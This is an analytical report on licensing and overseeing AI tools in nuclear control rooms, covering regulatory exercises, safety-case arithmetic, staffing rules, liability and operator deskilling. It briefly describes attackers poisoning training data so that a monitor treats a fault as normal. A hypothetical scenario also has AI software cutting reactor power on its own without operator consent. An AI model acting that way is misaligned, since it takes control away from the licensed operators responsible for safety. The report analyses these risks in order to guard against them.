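Regulators have tried out such arguments on mock cases. The Nuclear Energy Agency (NEA), part of the OECD, ran its first full RegLab exercise from August to October 2025, according to slides from OECD NEA (2025). The exercise covered AI that looks for anomalies in a plant's operating data in real time, similar to the early-warning monitors some plants already use. Regulators, licensees and technology developers took part. OECD NEA's *International RegLab Project reports on AI use in nuclear power plant operations* lists regulators or technical bodies from Canada, France, Japan, South Korea, Spain, Britain and the United States as supporters.

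*OECD NEA project gets ahead of AI use in nuclear industry* (Nuclear News, 2026) reports that the group started with a short problem statement, wrote a hypothetical use and a mock case covering safety, security, safeguards and the environment, and examined both in two workshops. Participants discussed whether a plant could use AI to justify running closer to its operating limits, and insisted on diverse and redundant barriers for this use. They suggested checking the AI's output with fixed rules or a physics model, or using the AI only as a second opinion on a conventional analysis. They also wanted independent checks on the data and tight boundaries to keep the AI within the conditions it was trained on.

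The RegLab group concluded that explainability alone is insufficient where a failure could seriously affect safety. There are good reasons to agree, since an explanation may help an engineer check one answer but doesn't show how often the model is wrong, and it doesn't help if the crew has no time to read it. Adelard adds that current methods don't reliably produce explanations that are both correct and understandable to operators. Because the RegLab case was hypothetical and the group tested no working system, its conclusion is better evidence of what regulators will ask for than of whether a plant can provide it.

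In May 2026, ONR (2026) published the findings of its own regulatory sandbox, an exercise in which regulators and companies work through a proposed use before anyone applies for approval. The sandbox covered two uses of AI, both involving images rather than control rooms. In one, AI would examine radiographs of welds for Rolls-Royce Submarines and the company building Hinkley Point C. In the other, it would help two decommissioning companies sort and characterise nuclear waste. Each model had a single task and stopped learning before use.

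ONR found no fundamental reason why these concepts would be incompatible with British regulation, but it approved neither. The result doesn't carry over easily to a control room because the plant, unlike a radiograph awaiting a specialist's second look, changes while the crew decides whether to believe a diagnosis.

The checks proposed in these cases could miss what the AI overlooks, and control-room tools could share this weakness. In the weld proposal, a radiographer would review every film on which the AI reports an unacceptable defect but only a sample of the films it clears. If the sample were one film in 20, 19 out of 20 missed defects would get past the radiographer. The waste-sorting proposal includes a separate radiation detector, but ONR describes it as checking the items that the AI has identified, so it might not catch those the AI overlooks. Similarly, a person who investigated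 only the warnings from an early-warning monitor would not discover what the monitor had missed.

### Where to place the claim

If nobody can show that the AI is reliable enough, the licensee can base the safety claim on something else, such as an independent protection system. In *Safe AI vs Safe use of AI*, Winther and Fredriksen (2025) distinguish between making AI safe and using it safely. They argue that when an independent protection system handles the danger, an AI failure is mainly a reliability problem. The plant loses production, but the reactor shuts down safely.

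Suppose AI controls the water supply to the steam generators. If it lets the level fall too low, the protection system shuts down the reactor. The AI causes this 0.1 times a year, and the protection system fails once in 10,000 demands. The unprotected event then occurs:

0.1 × 0.0001 = 0.00001 times a year

The licensee has to prove less about the AI when the safety claim does not rest on it alone. If a controller runs for *T* reactor-years without causing a shutdown, the rate at which it causes shutdowns is, with 95 per cent confidence, no higher than about 3/*T* per reactor-year. Showing that the rate is no higher than 0.1 takes 30 reactor-years, which a fleet of 21 reactors could accumulate in about 17 months. If the whole claim rested on the AI, the licensee would have to support a rate of 0.00001, or once in 100,000 years of reactor operation, which would take 300,000 reactor-years.

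The licensee doesn't have this record when it first applies, so it has to begin with simulations and a cautious trial. ONR suggests stricter controls in early operation, some of which the plant can relax as it gains experience. Winther and Fredriksen would also keep the old controller as a fallback, with a monitor that switches to it if the AI is likely to cause a problem. This fallback reduces shutdowns, but the licensee has to show that neither the monitor nor the AI can interfere with the protection system.

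AI can still make the plant less safe under this arrangement. If the old controller caused only 0.02 shutdowns a year, switching to the AI would raise the rate of unprotected events fivefold, from 0.000002 to 0.00001 a year. The licensee would need to show a benefit that justifies the increase, or reduce the number of AI-caused shutdowns.

The figures look very different if safety depends on advice. Take a disturbance that also occurs 0.1 times a year but requires the crew to choose the right response. An AI adviser is right 94 per cent of the time. If the crew always follows the advice, it makes the wrong choice:

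0.1 × 0.06 = 0.006 times a year

That is about once in 170 years, or 600 times as often as the unprotected event. To match the unprotected event's rate, the crew would have to catch all but one in 600 wrong answers. Showing this with 95 per cent confidence would take about 1,800 independent simulator runs without a failure.

Stein points out that experts check less when AI advises them, so it would also be a mistake to multiply the adviser's error rate by the crew's usual error rate. If a crew without AI misjudges one such disturbance in 20, multiplying gives 0.0003 wrong choices a year. But if wrong advice raises the crew's error rate to one in 4, the actual figure is 0.0015, five times as high.

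This comparison makes the adviser look less safe than it is, because many wrong answers are harmless and the protection system may still act. But if the plant's safety depends on the protection system, the licensee should base the safety claim on that system and treat the adviser's 94 per cent as a measure of usefulness.

### When failures have a common cause

The figure of 0.00001 assumes that whatever misleads the AI has no effect on the protection system. If one cause disables both in a share *c* of the AI-caused demands, the rate becomes:

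unprotected events a year = 0.1 × [c + (1 − c) × 0.0001]

| Share of demands with a common cause | Unprotected events a year | About once in |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.00001 | 100,000 years |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.00002 | 50,000 years |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.00011 | 9,100 years |
| 1 in 100 | 0.00101 | 990 years |

If only one demand in 100 shares a common cause with a failure of the protection system, the unprotected event becomes about 100 times as frequent. Its frequency then depends almost entirely on the common cause, and a better protection system would hardly help.

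The most obvious common cause is a shared sensor. If the AI and the protection system read the same faulty level transmitters, the AI may drain the steam generator while the protection system registers a normal level. Shared power supplies, networks and maintenance errors can have a similar effect. A less obvious common cause is shared training data. A plant might use one AI tool to control the water level and another to decide when technicians should calibrate the protection system's sensors. If both tools learned from the same bad data, the water-level control and the protection system could fail at the same time. The AI might also put the plant in a state that the protection system's designers never considered, where the figure of one failure in 10,000 demands no longer applies.

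Adelard notes that a second AI model may share the first one's errors even if its developers vary the training data or the order of the data, because wrong requirements or data can cause the same errors in both. CNSC, ONR and NRC also warn of common-cause failures when several reactors use the same AI system. A faulty update could then disrupt a whole fleet in the same week, which the calculation for one reactor doesn't cover.

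### Keeping the case valid after approval

A safety case describes a particular version of the software in a particular plant, and both change. In data drift, the inputs gradually stop resembling the training data, because sensors age or the plant operates differently. The overall error rate can increase even if every reading stays within its permitted range. For example, a model may be wrong 1 per cent of the time at full power and 10 per cent at reduced power. A plant that spends 95 per cent of its time at full power has an average error rate of:

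0.95 × 1 + 0.05 × 10 = 1.45 per cent

If the plant starts to follow electricity demand and spends only 60 per cent of its time at full power, the average rises to 4.6 per cent, even though the software hasn't changed. The case should therefore record how often each operating condition is likely to occur, as well as the permitted range. Repeating the original tests would not detect this rise, because an unchanged model generally produces the same outputs from the same inputs. The plant has to keep checking the model against new examples for which someone has independently established the right answer.

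Retraining can correct drift, but it can also create errors in situations unrelated to the reason for the change. Suppose the old version fails 20 out of 1,000 tests and the new one fails 12, including 5 that the old version passed. The new version is better on average, but operators who learned where the old one was weak now face 5 unfamiliar failures. Adelard therefore expects much more retesting than for ordinary software. ONR thinks that not every change needs complete revalidation and proposes assessing what each change affects. The two positions are compatible if a plant repeats all the tests whenever the model changes and uses the shorter assessment only for changes to the rest of the system, such as a new screen layout.

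Frequent updates also prevent a plant from building up a long operating record with any one version. If 21 reactors use one version for a year without an AI-caused shutdown, the rate of such shutdowns could still be up to 0.14 per reactor per year. If the vendor replaces the model every three months, each version accumulates only 5.25 reactor-years, and the rate could be up to 0.57. A plant that uses a vendor's online model should have a contract that fixes the version, because otherwise the vendor could change it without the plant's knowledge.

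A rate of 0.1 a year doesn't cover cyber-attacks, because it describes faults that arrive at random, whereas an attacker can choose the worst moment and cause several failures together. CNSC, ONR and NRC point out that attackers can also target AI through its training data. An attacker might teach a monitor to treat a certain fault as normal, and ordinary tests would be unlikely to reveal it. Plant staff therefore have to know where their data, models and software components came from and keep checking them. They also need to look for indirect connections between office systems and plant systems. According to Bye, nuclear plants have no direct link between the two, but there may be a weak indirect one, and a document assistant that starts to receive live plant data could strengthen it.

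### When to withdraw the system

Before the system enters service, the licensee should decide what results would make it stop using the system. After a year of savings, managers will find it easier to explain away a bad result. The table gives possible rules for when to stop using the AI that controls the steam generators' water supply. The case assumes that this AI causes 0.1 shutdowns a year.

| Event | Response |
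|---|---|
| The AI causes one shutdown | Return to the old controller until engineers find the cause |
| It causes two at one reactor within a year | Withdraw it there and review the assumed rate |
| One cause affects both the AI and the protection system | Withdraw it at every plant that uses it |
| The plant leaves the operating conditions stated in the case | Switch it off until they return |
| Someone finds an unexplained change to the model or its data | Disconnect it and recheck decisions that relied on it |

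If the assumed rate of 0.1 AI-caused shutdowns a year is right, a reactor has about a 10 per cent chance of at least one in any year, so a single shutdown doesn't disprove the safety case. Two or more would happen by chance in only about one year in 200. Even one fault shared with the protection system, however, would contradict the assumption on which the whole calculation depends.

Withdrawing the AI system also has to remain practical. The plant should run the old controller regularly, because equipment left idle for years may not work when needed. If engineers reduced manual inspections because the AI was monitoring the equipment, they have to restore those inspections when they switch the AI off, or the plant would have less protection than it had before buying the software.

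## Staffing the control room and assigning responsibility

A plant that may have to switch off its AI at short notice needs enough qualified people on shift to work without it. US regulations set the minimum crew size and restrict who may operate the controls. They also affect who is responsible for a mistake, which is harder to determine when software has contributed to the decision.

### The rules for existing American plants

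Section 50.54 of the NRC's regulations sets conditions for every plant's operating licence. The licensee may let only licensed operators, licensed senior operators and supervised trainees work the controls. "Controls" means only the devices that directly change the chain reaction or the reactor's power. A licensed operator must be at the controls of every fuelled reactor at all times. Unless the reactor is cold or refuelling, someone with a senior licence must also be in the control room.

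The NRC requires at least two senior operators and two operators for one running reactor. Two reactors that share a control room need just one more operator. The NRC published these minimums in July 1983 as part of its response to Three Mile Island. Only licensed people count toward them, so an AI tool can't fill one of the places. Unless the NRC grants an exemption, a plant that buys such a tool can save only on staff above the minimum, such as the engineers who screen early-warning messages.

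In an emergency, the crew may have to break a licence condition to protect the public, for example by running equipment outside its permitted limits. The regulations allow this if the action is needed immediately and no permitted action would obviously protect the public as well. A senior operator must approve the action beforehand. Software may recommend it but can't authorise it.

Part 55 of the regulations covers the operator's personal licence, whose conditions FindLaw reproduces. The licence is valid only for the named plant and the controls it specifies, and the holder must observe all NRC rules. To stay active, the holder must work at least seven 8-hour or five 12-hour shifts every quarter.

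Some of the rules on licensing control-room staff may soon change. *Nuclear Reactor Regulation Overhaul Proposed* (gHale, 2026) describes an NRC proposal from September 2026 that would apply to existing plants, allow more flexibility in licensing control-room staff, and revise the rules for reporting defects and non-emergency events. Part 55 is among the rules under revision, according to *The Future of Operator Licensing* (NRC, 2026). The final version is due on 31 March 2027, according to a schedule published in May, *Expected NRC Executive Order 14300 Rulemaking Timeline* (Nuclear Innovation Alliance, 2026). The proposal appeared two months later than that schedule projected, so the final rule may also be late.

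A separate NRC proposal from July 2026 could make it easier to install AI. Nuclear News' *A closer look at the NRC's reactor licensing revamp* (2026) describes the proposal's 17 key provisions, none of which concerns crew size. Section 50.59 currently lets a licensee modify a plant without NRC approval if the modification increases risk no more than minimally. One provision would change the section to let licensees show this with calculated risk figures. That seems reasonable for a pump with a long failure record, but nobody can yet calculate a reliable failure probability for most AI components.

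### Part 53

In March 2026, the NRC finished Part 53, a new set of rules for future plants, which took effect on 29 April (NRC, 2026). Companies can still choose to apply under the older rules.

Part 53, which CustomsMobile's *Title 10* reproduces, divides plants into two classes. A "self-reliant-mitigation facility" needs no human action to deal with the accidents that its designers have to analyse. All other plants are "interaction-dependent". To qualify as self-reliant, a company must show that:

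- the plant meets its safety criteria without anyone acting, in the design analysis and in the risk assessment
- none of the functions required for safety relies on a person
- no credible human error, whether a wrong action or a missed one, can disable the safety features, and no equipment failure would require manual operation
- no human action is important as an additional layer of defence

The condition about human error matters most for AI advice. A bad diagnosis from software could lead a crew to cut back the emergency pumps, as the operators at Three Mile Island did. In a plant that meets the condition, bad advice could stop production but couldn't lead anyone to disable the safety features. The rule doesn't prohibit AI from taking over a safety function from a person, but the company would have to show that the AI was reliable enough. This is much easier to show for natural effects,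 such as heat escaping through the reactor vessel.

Every applicant in either class must submit a functional requirements analysis, which explains how the plant fulfils its safety functions. A function allocation then assigns these functions to human action, automation, powered equipment, passive equipment or the plant's inherent characteristics. The allocation covers only safety functions, so a tool that advises on pump seals might not appear in it. The tool should appear in the "concept of operations", which must describe the roles of staff and automation in normal work, disturbances and maintenance.

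Self-reliant plants have "generally licensed" operators, who need no individual licence from the NRC.

| | Individual licence | General licence |
|---|---|---|
| How a person gets it | Applies to the NRC and passes an examination | Gets it automatically with a job that may involve working the controls |
| Who gives the examination | The NRC, or the company with the NRC's permission | The company, under a programme that the NRC has approved |
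| When it ends | After six years unless renewed, or when the job ends | When the job ends |
| What the NRC can do about misconduct | Modify, suspend or revoke it | Suspend it for that person |

General licences still involve training and tests, and a company must remove anyone who fails the periodic examination from operating duties. But the NRC no longer decides person by person who is fit to operate the plant.

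Part 53 sets no minimum crew size. Each company submits a staffing plan for the NRC's approval. For an interaction-dependent plant, the company must support its staffing numbers with studies of the operators' work. For a self-reliant plant, it must show that someone will monitor the reactor continuously and that responsibility will never lapse between shifts. Both types of plant need access to a person with engineering expertise who knows the plant, which is a looser version of the shift technical advisor requirement.

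### Remote operation and automatic power changes

Part 53 doesn't require operators to sit near the reactor. They must be able to start a shutdown immediately "from their location", which could be another city. At a self-reliant plant, they must also be able to receive operating data, send out staff promptly and carry out their part of the emergency plan.

A remote operator needs a working connection. If a link is available 99.9 per cent of the time, it is down for almost nine hours a year:

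8,760 × 0.001 ≈ 8.8 hours

A cautious design would shut the reactor down automatically if the link were lost for more than a short time. Otherwise the operator would be responsible for a reactor that nobody could monitor or stop.

Part 53 is also more permissive about automation. At existing plants, a licensed operator must know and consent before anyone uses equipment that may affect the chain reaction. Under Part 53, a licensed person only has to be monitoring plant conditions at the time (eCFR, *Facility licensee requirements*).

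Even this condition doesn't apply when the reactor automatically follows electricity demand. In that case, either an operator, an automated control system or a protection system with extra-cautious limits must be able to refuse a demand that would challenge safety. The rule doesn't exclude AI from serving as the automated control system. But if the same AI changed the reactor's power and decided which demands to refuse, it would be checking itself. A company should use separate, simpler equipment to refuse unsafe demands, and let the operator refuse them as well.

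### Arguments about smaller crews

The best argument for flexible staffing is cost. Suppose a plant needs four licensed people on shift and has five crews, so that it employs 20, at $200,000 each. That is $4 million a year. A 1,000-megawatt reactor that runs 90 per cent of the time spreads this over 7.9 million megawatt-hours, or about 51 cents each. A 5-megawatt reactor produces only 39,400 megawatt-hours:

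4,000,000 / 39,400 ≈ $101 per megawatt-hour

That alone could make the small reactor uneconomic. Perkins Coie's *NRC Finalizes a New Risk-Informed, Technology-Inclusive Regulatory Framework for Advanced Reactors* (2026) predicts that the new staffing rules will considerably reduce operating costs for some small designs, particularly in remote places. K&L Gates' *Navigating Nuclear What Part 53 Previews for Future Rulemakings* (2026) explains that an unusual crew size requires an exemption under the older rules. The NRC has been willing to consider such cases, and in 2021 it accepted NuScale's plan for three licensed operators to run up to 12 small reactors from one control room.

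The NRC's chairman, Ho Nieh, argues that the old rules reflect what engineers knew when they built the first wave of reactors, according to Nuclear News' *NRC unveils Part 53 final rule* (2026). The article also reports that some parties complained that earlier drafts of the rule were too rigid, or even unusable. Perkins Coie notes that the first applicants will have no precedents and that the NRC is still writing some of the guidance.

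The main safety objection is that operators are there partly to handle events that the analysis missed. A plant counts as self-reliant because its analysis shows that nobody needs to act, so an error in the analysis could also leave the plant understaffed. The NRC has hedged against this by still requiring a person who monitors the reactor and can shut it down, but that person may have to monitor several reactors.

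Suppose one operator supervises 10 reactors, and each needs an hour of full attention once a month. When one does, the chance that another already has the operator's attention is:

9 × 12 × 1 / 8,760 ≈ 1.2 per cent

With 120 such hours a year, two would overlap about once every eight months. This may be tolerable if the problems are unrelated. But if a storm disturbs the grid or a faulty update reaches all 10 reactors, the operator has 10 problems at once. A staffing plan based on average workload would not account for this, so the company should test its crew on the worst shared event it can think of. No plant has yet operated under Part 53, and experience with large crews at older reactors is of little help.

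### How Britain does it

Britain has no state examination for reactor operators. The standard conditions that the Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) attaches to every nuclear site licence require the licensee to use only "suitably qualified and experienced" people for work that may affect safety. The licensee appoints "duly authorised persons" to control and supervise operations. ONR inspects these arrangements and can declare a person unfit for the role. It sets no national crew size, so each licensee has to justify its own.

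The British approach makes the company clearly responsible for its operators' competence. When the plant installs a diagnostic tool, the company can change what it requires of operators without waiting for a national examination to be updated. The drawback is that the company that decides who is qualified also pays for delays and shutdowns. An American operator with a personal licence has a formal duty to the regulator, which can help the operator resist a manager who wants to keep the plant running. Part 53's general licence moves the United States some way towards the British approach.

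### Four kinds of responsibility

After an accident, people often ask who was responsible as if there could be only one answer. The law separates several questions.

| Responsibility | Who has it | Possible consequences |
|---|---|---|
| Safety of the plant | Licensee | Fines, orders, loss of the plant's licence |
| Conduct at the controls | Licensed operator | Reprimand, suspension, loss of the personal licence |
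| Quality of the product | Supplier | Duty to report defects, claims under the contract |
| Damage to the public | In most countries, the licensee alone | Compensation, mostly from insurance |

The licensee remains responsible for safety even when it hires contractors or buys software. A contract clause in which the vendor "accepts responsibility" for a diagnostic tool may help the licensee recover money, but it doesn't change the licensee's obligations to the regulator.

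An operator can lose a personal licence for a wilful violation. The NRC can also act on any conduct it considers a hazard to safe operation, even without bad intent, so it could act against an operator who carelessly followed AI advice. In 2025, the NRC took 71 enforcement actions of the more serious kind against licensees, other companies and individuals (Morgan Lewis, 2026).

The supplier's duties depend on what the product is for. Part 21 of the American regulations requires a company that supplies safety-related components to notify the NRC of defects that could create a substantial safety hazard. An advisory tool would usually fall outside this rule because the licensee has avoided relying on it for safety. Avoiding that reliance is still the right way to design a plant. However, a vendor that discovers its tool mistakes failing seals for faulty transmitters may then have no legal duty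 to warn every plant that uses it. The licensee should put that duty in the contract, with a deadline in hours or days. The July proposal would also end NRC oversight of suppliers "when appropriate", which would make contracts more important.

Compensation for the public works differently from ordinary product liability. Under the Paris and Vienna conventions, which many nuclear countries follow, the company that runs the plant (the "operator" in the conventions, not the person at the controls) pays for nuclear damage even if it did nothing wrong. Victims generally can't sue the supplier. The company can recover money from a supplier only if their contract expressly allows it, or from an individual who intended the damage. The Price-Anderson Act in the United States has a similar result, because other parties can be legally liable but the plant's insurance pays for them.

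Channelling helps victims, who don't have to prove whether a valve, an operator or a neural network was at fault. It also keeps suppliers in the market. India's 2010 liability law let plant owners recover money from suppliers of defective equipment, which deterred foreign reactor builders for years. But channelling also leaves an AI vendor with less to lose from an accident than it would have in most industries. New EU rules on product liability, which member states must apply from 9 December 2026, treat software as a product but exclude nuclear accidents that the conventions cover.

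### What the EU AI Act adds

The EU's AI Act requires the provider of a "high-risk" AI system to design it so that people can oversee it effectively. They must be able to:

- understand what the system can and can't do, and notice when it goes wrong
- stay aware of automation bias
- interpret its output correctly
- disregard, override or reverse that output
- interrupt the system, with a stop button or something similar

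The organisation that uses the system must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. It must also keep the system's automatic logs for at least six months.

The Act's high-risk uses include safety components in the management and operation of critical infrastructure, including the supply of electricity. A component counts if it performs a safety function or if its failure would endanger people or property. A document search tool in a nuclear plant would therefore normally fall outside the high-risk rules. The rules could well cover an AI system that controls the injection flow to a pump seal. An early-warning monitor is a borderline case because a vendor can argue that the fixed alarm and the protection system provide the protection. A licensee would do better to ask for the features required of high-risk systems in any tool that advises the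 crew than to spend months on the classification.

The high-risk duties were due to apply from August 2026, but amendments the EU agreed in 2026 postpone them to 2 December 2027 for uses on this list. The duties apply to a system put on the market before that date only if its design later changes significantly.

Nuclear plants already do much of this, including training their operators and giving them authority to act. The Act adds a duty on the software company, whereas nuclear law mostly leaves the licensee to manage that company. The Act doesn't set a minimum time that operators must be given to respond, or a number of simulator runs needed to prove that oversight works, so a stop button would satisfy part of it even if the operator typically reached the button too late.

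### The moral crumple zone

In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish argues that a human operator in an automated system can act like a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. When the system fails, the nearest operator takes the blame despite having had little control over what happened, and this protects the reputation of the technology and its makers. Three Mile Island is one of her main examples.

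The operators at Three Mile Island made the accident worse by cutting back the emergency pumps. A crew at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, which had a reactor from the same manufacturer, had done the same in September 1977 after a relief valve stuck open. Engineers at the manufacturer recognised the danger and wrote memos calling for clearer instructions to operators, but the warning never reached the crew at Three Mile Island. The presidential commission that investigated the accident criticised the operators' actions, but also their training, their procedures, the control room and the industry's failure to learn from Davis-Besse.

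International experts first blamed the Chernobyl accident mainly on the crew's violations. In 1992, they revised their account and gave much more weight to the reactor's design, which the operators had not fully known about. By then, a Soviet court had convicted managers and staff of the plant, but none of the designers.

AI could make this unfairness worse. A vendor can describe its product as "only advisory", and a licensee can say that a qualified person approved every action. Both statements may be true even if that person had only 30 seconds to question a diagnosis based on 50 sensors.

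If nobody in particular is responsible for a reactor, nobody clearly has the authority to stop it. A named, trained person who can shut it down without asking permission is a safeguard, partly because that person can act on something the designers didn't foresee. At Fukushima Daiichi in March 2011, the site superintendent, Masao Yoshida, kept pumping seawater into a damaged reactor after the company told him to stop. Skitka and colleagues also found in experiments that accountability can make people more careful.

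The two positions conflict less than they seem to. Elish objects to holding people responsible for things they couldn't control, and the reply depends on their having control. So a plant should keep the responsible person and be able to show that this person has enough authority, time and information to have that control.

Operators need the authority to overrule the AI in practice as well as in written procedures. If managers praised every operator who followed the AI and questioned every operator who overruled it, operators would soon learn that following it was safer for their careers. A plant can check whether operators have this authority by looking at what happened to the last person who stopped a pump or a reactor and turned out to be wrong.

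Simulator trials can test whether crews have enough time. Under the time budget for the fast-failing pump seal, nearly a quarter of crews would have run out of time. Blaming one of those crews would make no sense, because the plant had accepted a design with that failure rate. Accident investigators apply a similar idea, called the substitution test, when they ask whether another qualified person in the same position would probably have done the same. If three out of five crews accept a false message in trials, a crew that accepts it in the plant hasn't been unusually careless.

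The operator needs an independent reading that could reveal a mistake by the AI, and a reason to look at it. Having the correct value stored somewhere in the plant computer isn't enough. The operator also needs to know the tool's weaknesses. If the vendor knew that the model was unreliable at reduced power and the crew didn't, most of the blame belongs with the vendor or with whoever failed to pass on the warning.

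### The pump seal in three versions

Suppose the seal of pump A is failing fast again, and leak-off will reach the plant's limit in 12 minutes.

After 2 minutes, the AI displays an incorrect message that the leak-off transmitter is faulty. The crew believes it and keeps the pump running past the limit. If a separate flow meter was visible in the control room and the procedure told the crew to check it, the crew had 10 minutes to do so and bears part of the blame. If the only other meter was a local gauge that takes 15 minutes to reach, the crew bears almost none, and the licensee has to explain why it relied on a check that nobody could make in time. The vendor has to explain the incorrect message, especially if other plants had already reported similar ones.

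Suppose the AI correctly warns that a seal is failing, but the supervisor dismisses the warning because only one in 20 has been real. This is understandable but hard to defend if the supervisor checked nothing. Even at those odds, acting on the warning is worthwhile if ignoring a real fault would do more than 19 times as much harm as responding to a false warning, and looking at a second meter takes almost no effort. If the supervisor did check, and the second meter wrongly showed a normal flow, the decision was reasonable even though it was wrong. Punishing it would teach other crews to obey the software. The licensee should also answer for leaving a tool with so many false warnings in the control room.

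**The AI reduces power itself.** The software detects the leak and starts to lower the reactor's power by 3 per cent a minute. This looks cautious, but the pump keeps turning and the pressure across the seal hardly changes, so the leak continues to grow. When leak-off reaches the limit 12 minutes later, the reactor is still at 64 per cent:

100 − 12 × 3 = 64

When support software lowers reactor power on its own, the crew has to work out why power is falling. At an existing American plant, the licensee would be accountable for letting software change the power without a licensed operator's consent. Part 53's exception for automatic power changes would not cover this change, because it applies only to responses to outside demand. The operators can't fairly be blamed for an action they neither ordered nor expected. They are responsible for what they do after they understand it, provided the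 display showed the power reduction and they had a working way to stop it.

### What to record

Investigators need records from before the outcome was known to make any of these distinctions, because afterwards people tend to remember the right answer as more obvious than it was.

| Party | What it should have recorded |
|---|---|
| AI system | The model version, the readings it used, its output, when and on which screen the output appeared, and any action it took |
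| Crew | Which readings it checked, what it decided and why, who approved the decision, and any objection |
| Licensee | Who had authority to overrule the AI, the crew's training on it, the measured response times, and the reasons for accepting the tool |
| Supplier | Training data and test results for each version, known weaknesses, every change, and when it told each customer about a defect |

All the systems need the same clock. If the AI's clock is 3 minutes behind the plant computer's, its log shows each message 3 minutes too early, and an investigator could conclude that the crew ignored a message it had not yet received. The crew shouldn't have to write long explanations during a disturbance, so the software can save what was on the screens, and an operator can add a short reason afterwards, marked as written later.

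The EU's six-month minimum for keeping logs is too short for slow faults. A seal may wear for a year before it fails, and by then the first log entries could be gone. It would be safer to keep the records for at least as long as the equipment is in service, along with a copy of each model version so that engineers can rerun it on the same readings.

Three sections of NRC regulations already require American plants to keep records, notify the NRC of certain events and submit written reports. These duties depend on what happened to the plant, so if the AI gives a dangerous diagnosis and an operator rejects it in time, there may be nothing to report. Such near misses are the best warning other plants could get, and they also show what the operator contributed. The September proposal would reduce routine reporting further. Licensees that use the same tool should therefore share these cases with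 each other and with the vendor. They should leave out the operators' names, since people who expect punishment are less likely to report that they nearly believed the AI.

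## Keeping operators' skills

An operator who rejects a dangerous AI diagnosis has to be able to work out a better one. Operators keep that ability through practice, and AI takes over some of the work that gives them practice. A crew could therefore pass every simulator trial in a tool's first year and be unable to cope without the tool by its tenth year.

### Bainbridge's argument

Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, argued that automating a process can make the operator's job harder. In outline:

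1. Designers automate the tasks they know how to specify. The operator is left to watch the automation and take over when it fails.
2. The operator therefore practises less. Physical skills deteriorate, and knowledge of the plant gets harder to recall, because recall depends on frequent use.
3. The operator usually has to take over when something has already gone wrong, which takes more skill than normal operation.
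4. Watching doesn't replace the lost practice. Even a motivated person can't watch a display on which little happens for more than about half an hour and stay attentive. Logging the readings helps little, since people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.
5. The operator can't check the computer's decisions as it makes them, because the plant installed it to decide faster and weigh more factors than a person can.

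An operator who has watched automatic flow control for years and suddenly has to adjust the valve by hand might open it too far, see the flow overshoot and then close it too far. It is then hard to tell whether the plant has a fault or the operator is causing the swings.

Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automation, which rarely needs a person to intervene, may require the most spending on training. Those training costs could offset some of the savings a company expects from buying AI.

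The argument implies that skills will decline, but it doesn't establish how fast or how far. It also applies better to some AI tools than to others. For example, an operator has no time to check each adjustment by a controller that moves a valve every second, but a crew has weeks to question a diagnosis of slow seal wear.

### Lost skills and missing skills

*AI as Teammate* (2026), a paper on medical training, uses "deskilling" only for the loss of a skill someone once had. In principle, resuming practice should restore the skill. The loss is easy to detect if the person has an earlier test score. Someone who never learned the skill has no such score and may not know anything is missing. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) warns that people who rely on AI agents may never develop the basic skills they need to intervene.

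A reactor operator needs manual skill to move a valve or a control rod smoothly, and diagnostic skill to work out from the readings what is wrong. Losing diagnostic skill is probably the greater worry, since conventional controllers took over much of the fine adjustment long ago and new AI tools are meant to explain faults.

### Airline pilots

Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014), in *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, tested 16 working Boeing 747 pilots in a NASA flight simulator. The pilots averaged nearly 18,000 flying hours, mostly in automated aircraft. They flew with the autopilot and by hand, then had to navigate without the flight computer.

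The pilots' manual skills had mostly survived. While arriving at the airport, they missed 5 of 48 assigned altitudes when flying by hand and 1 of 48 on autopilot, a difference that could be due to chance. They did worse when they had to break off a landing, a very busy part of a flight. In one of the two hand-flown conditions, they missed 12 of 32 assigned speeds.

The pilots did much worse at navigation. All 16 had learned to navigate by radio beacon, but none still practised it, and only one finished without a significant error. Seven misjudged the point for breaking off the approach, and three descended below the permitted minimum. All but one tuned the beacon correctly, so they remembered how to use the equipment, but they had trouble keeping track of where they were and what came next.

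The researchers also made instruments fail after secretly disabling the system that warns of such failures. When an altimeter lagged, all 16 pilots noticed that something was wrong, but only 11 checked the other altimeters. The other five all strayed from their assigned altitude. A reactor operator with a drifting flow transmitter needs the same habit of checking a second instrument.

The study had no comparison group of pilots who had flown without automation and no earlier scores for the pilots it tested, so it shows what they could not do but not that automation was the cause. Casner and colleagues rely partly on a 1971 experiment in which pilots trained and then did not fly for four months. Those pilots kept their hand-eye skills, but their memory for procedures and their mental calculation got worse. Manual skill may be less durable than this suggests. *Flying the Needles*, a study cited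 in *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (2026), concluded that cockpit automation erodes pilots' fine-motor flying skills.

In the best-known accident of this kind, Air France Flight 447, the pilots failed to recognise a stall after their speed sensors iced up. Casner and colleagues simulated a similar sensor failure, and 15 of their 16 pilots flew until the stall warning went off. French investigators found that the copilots of Flight 447 had never trained in manual flying at high altitude, so they may have lacked the skill rather than lost it. Stein uses the accident to show that skills shaped by automation can be fragile, but cautions against blaming automation bias alone.

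### Doctors who used AI

In a colonoscopy, a doctor searches the bowel for adenomas, growths that can become cancerous. AI can mark suspicious spots on the video. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied 19 experienced doctors at four Polish clinics, where the AI was on for some days and off for others. They compared examinations done without AI in the three months before its introduction with examinations done without AI in the three months after. Doctors found an adenoma in 28.4 per cent of the earlier examinations and 22.4 per cent of the later ones, a fall of 6 points (95 per cent confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

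The decline remained after the researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex, but there are other possible explanations. Poland had suspended its screening programme, so the clinics took more patients from their waiting lists, and the number of examinations rose from 795 to 1,382. The patients may have differed in ways the data did not capture, and the doctors may have been busier. With AI, doctors found adenomas in 25.3 per cent of examinations, a lower rate than before AI was introduced. This fits a loss of skill that the AI partly offset, but it also fits a change in patients or workload that reduced detection whether or not doctors used AI. Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, classes such before-and-after results as a signal that needs to be tested in better studies.

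Three months is also very little time for doctors with an average of 28 years' experience to lose a skill. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that the doctors had become less motivated and less focused when working without AI. If so, their performance might recover quickly once the AI was removed.

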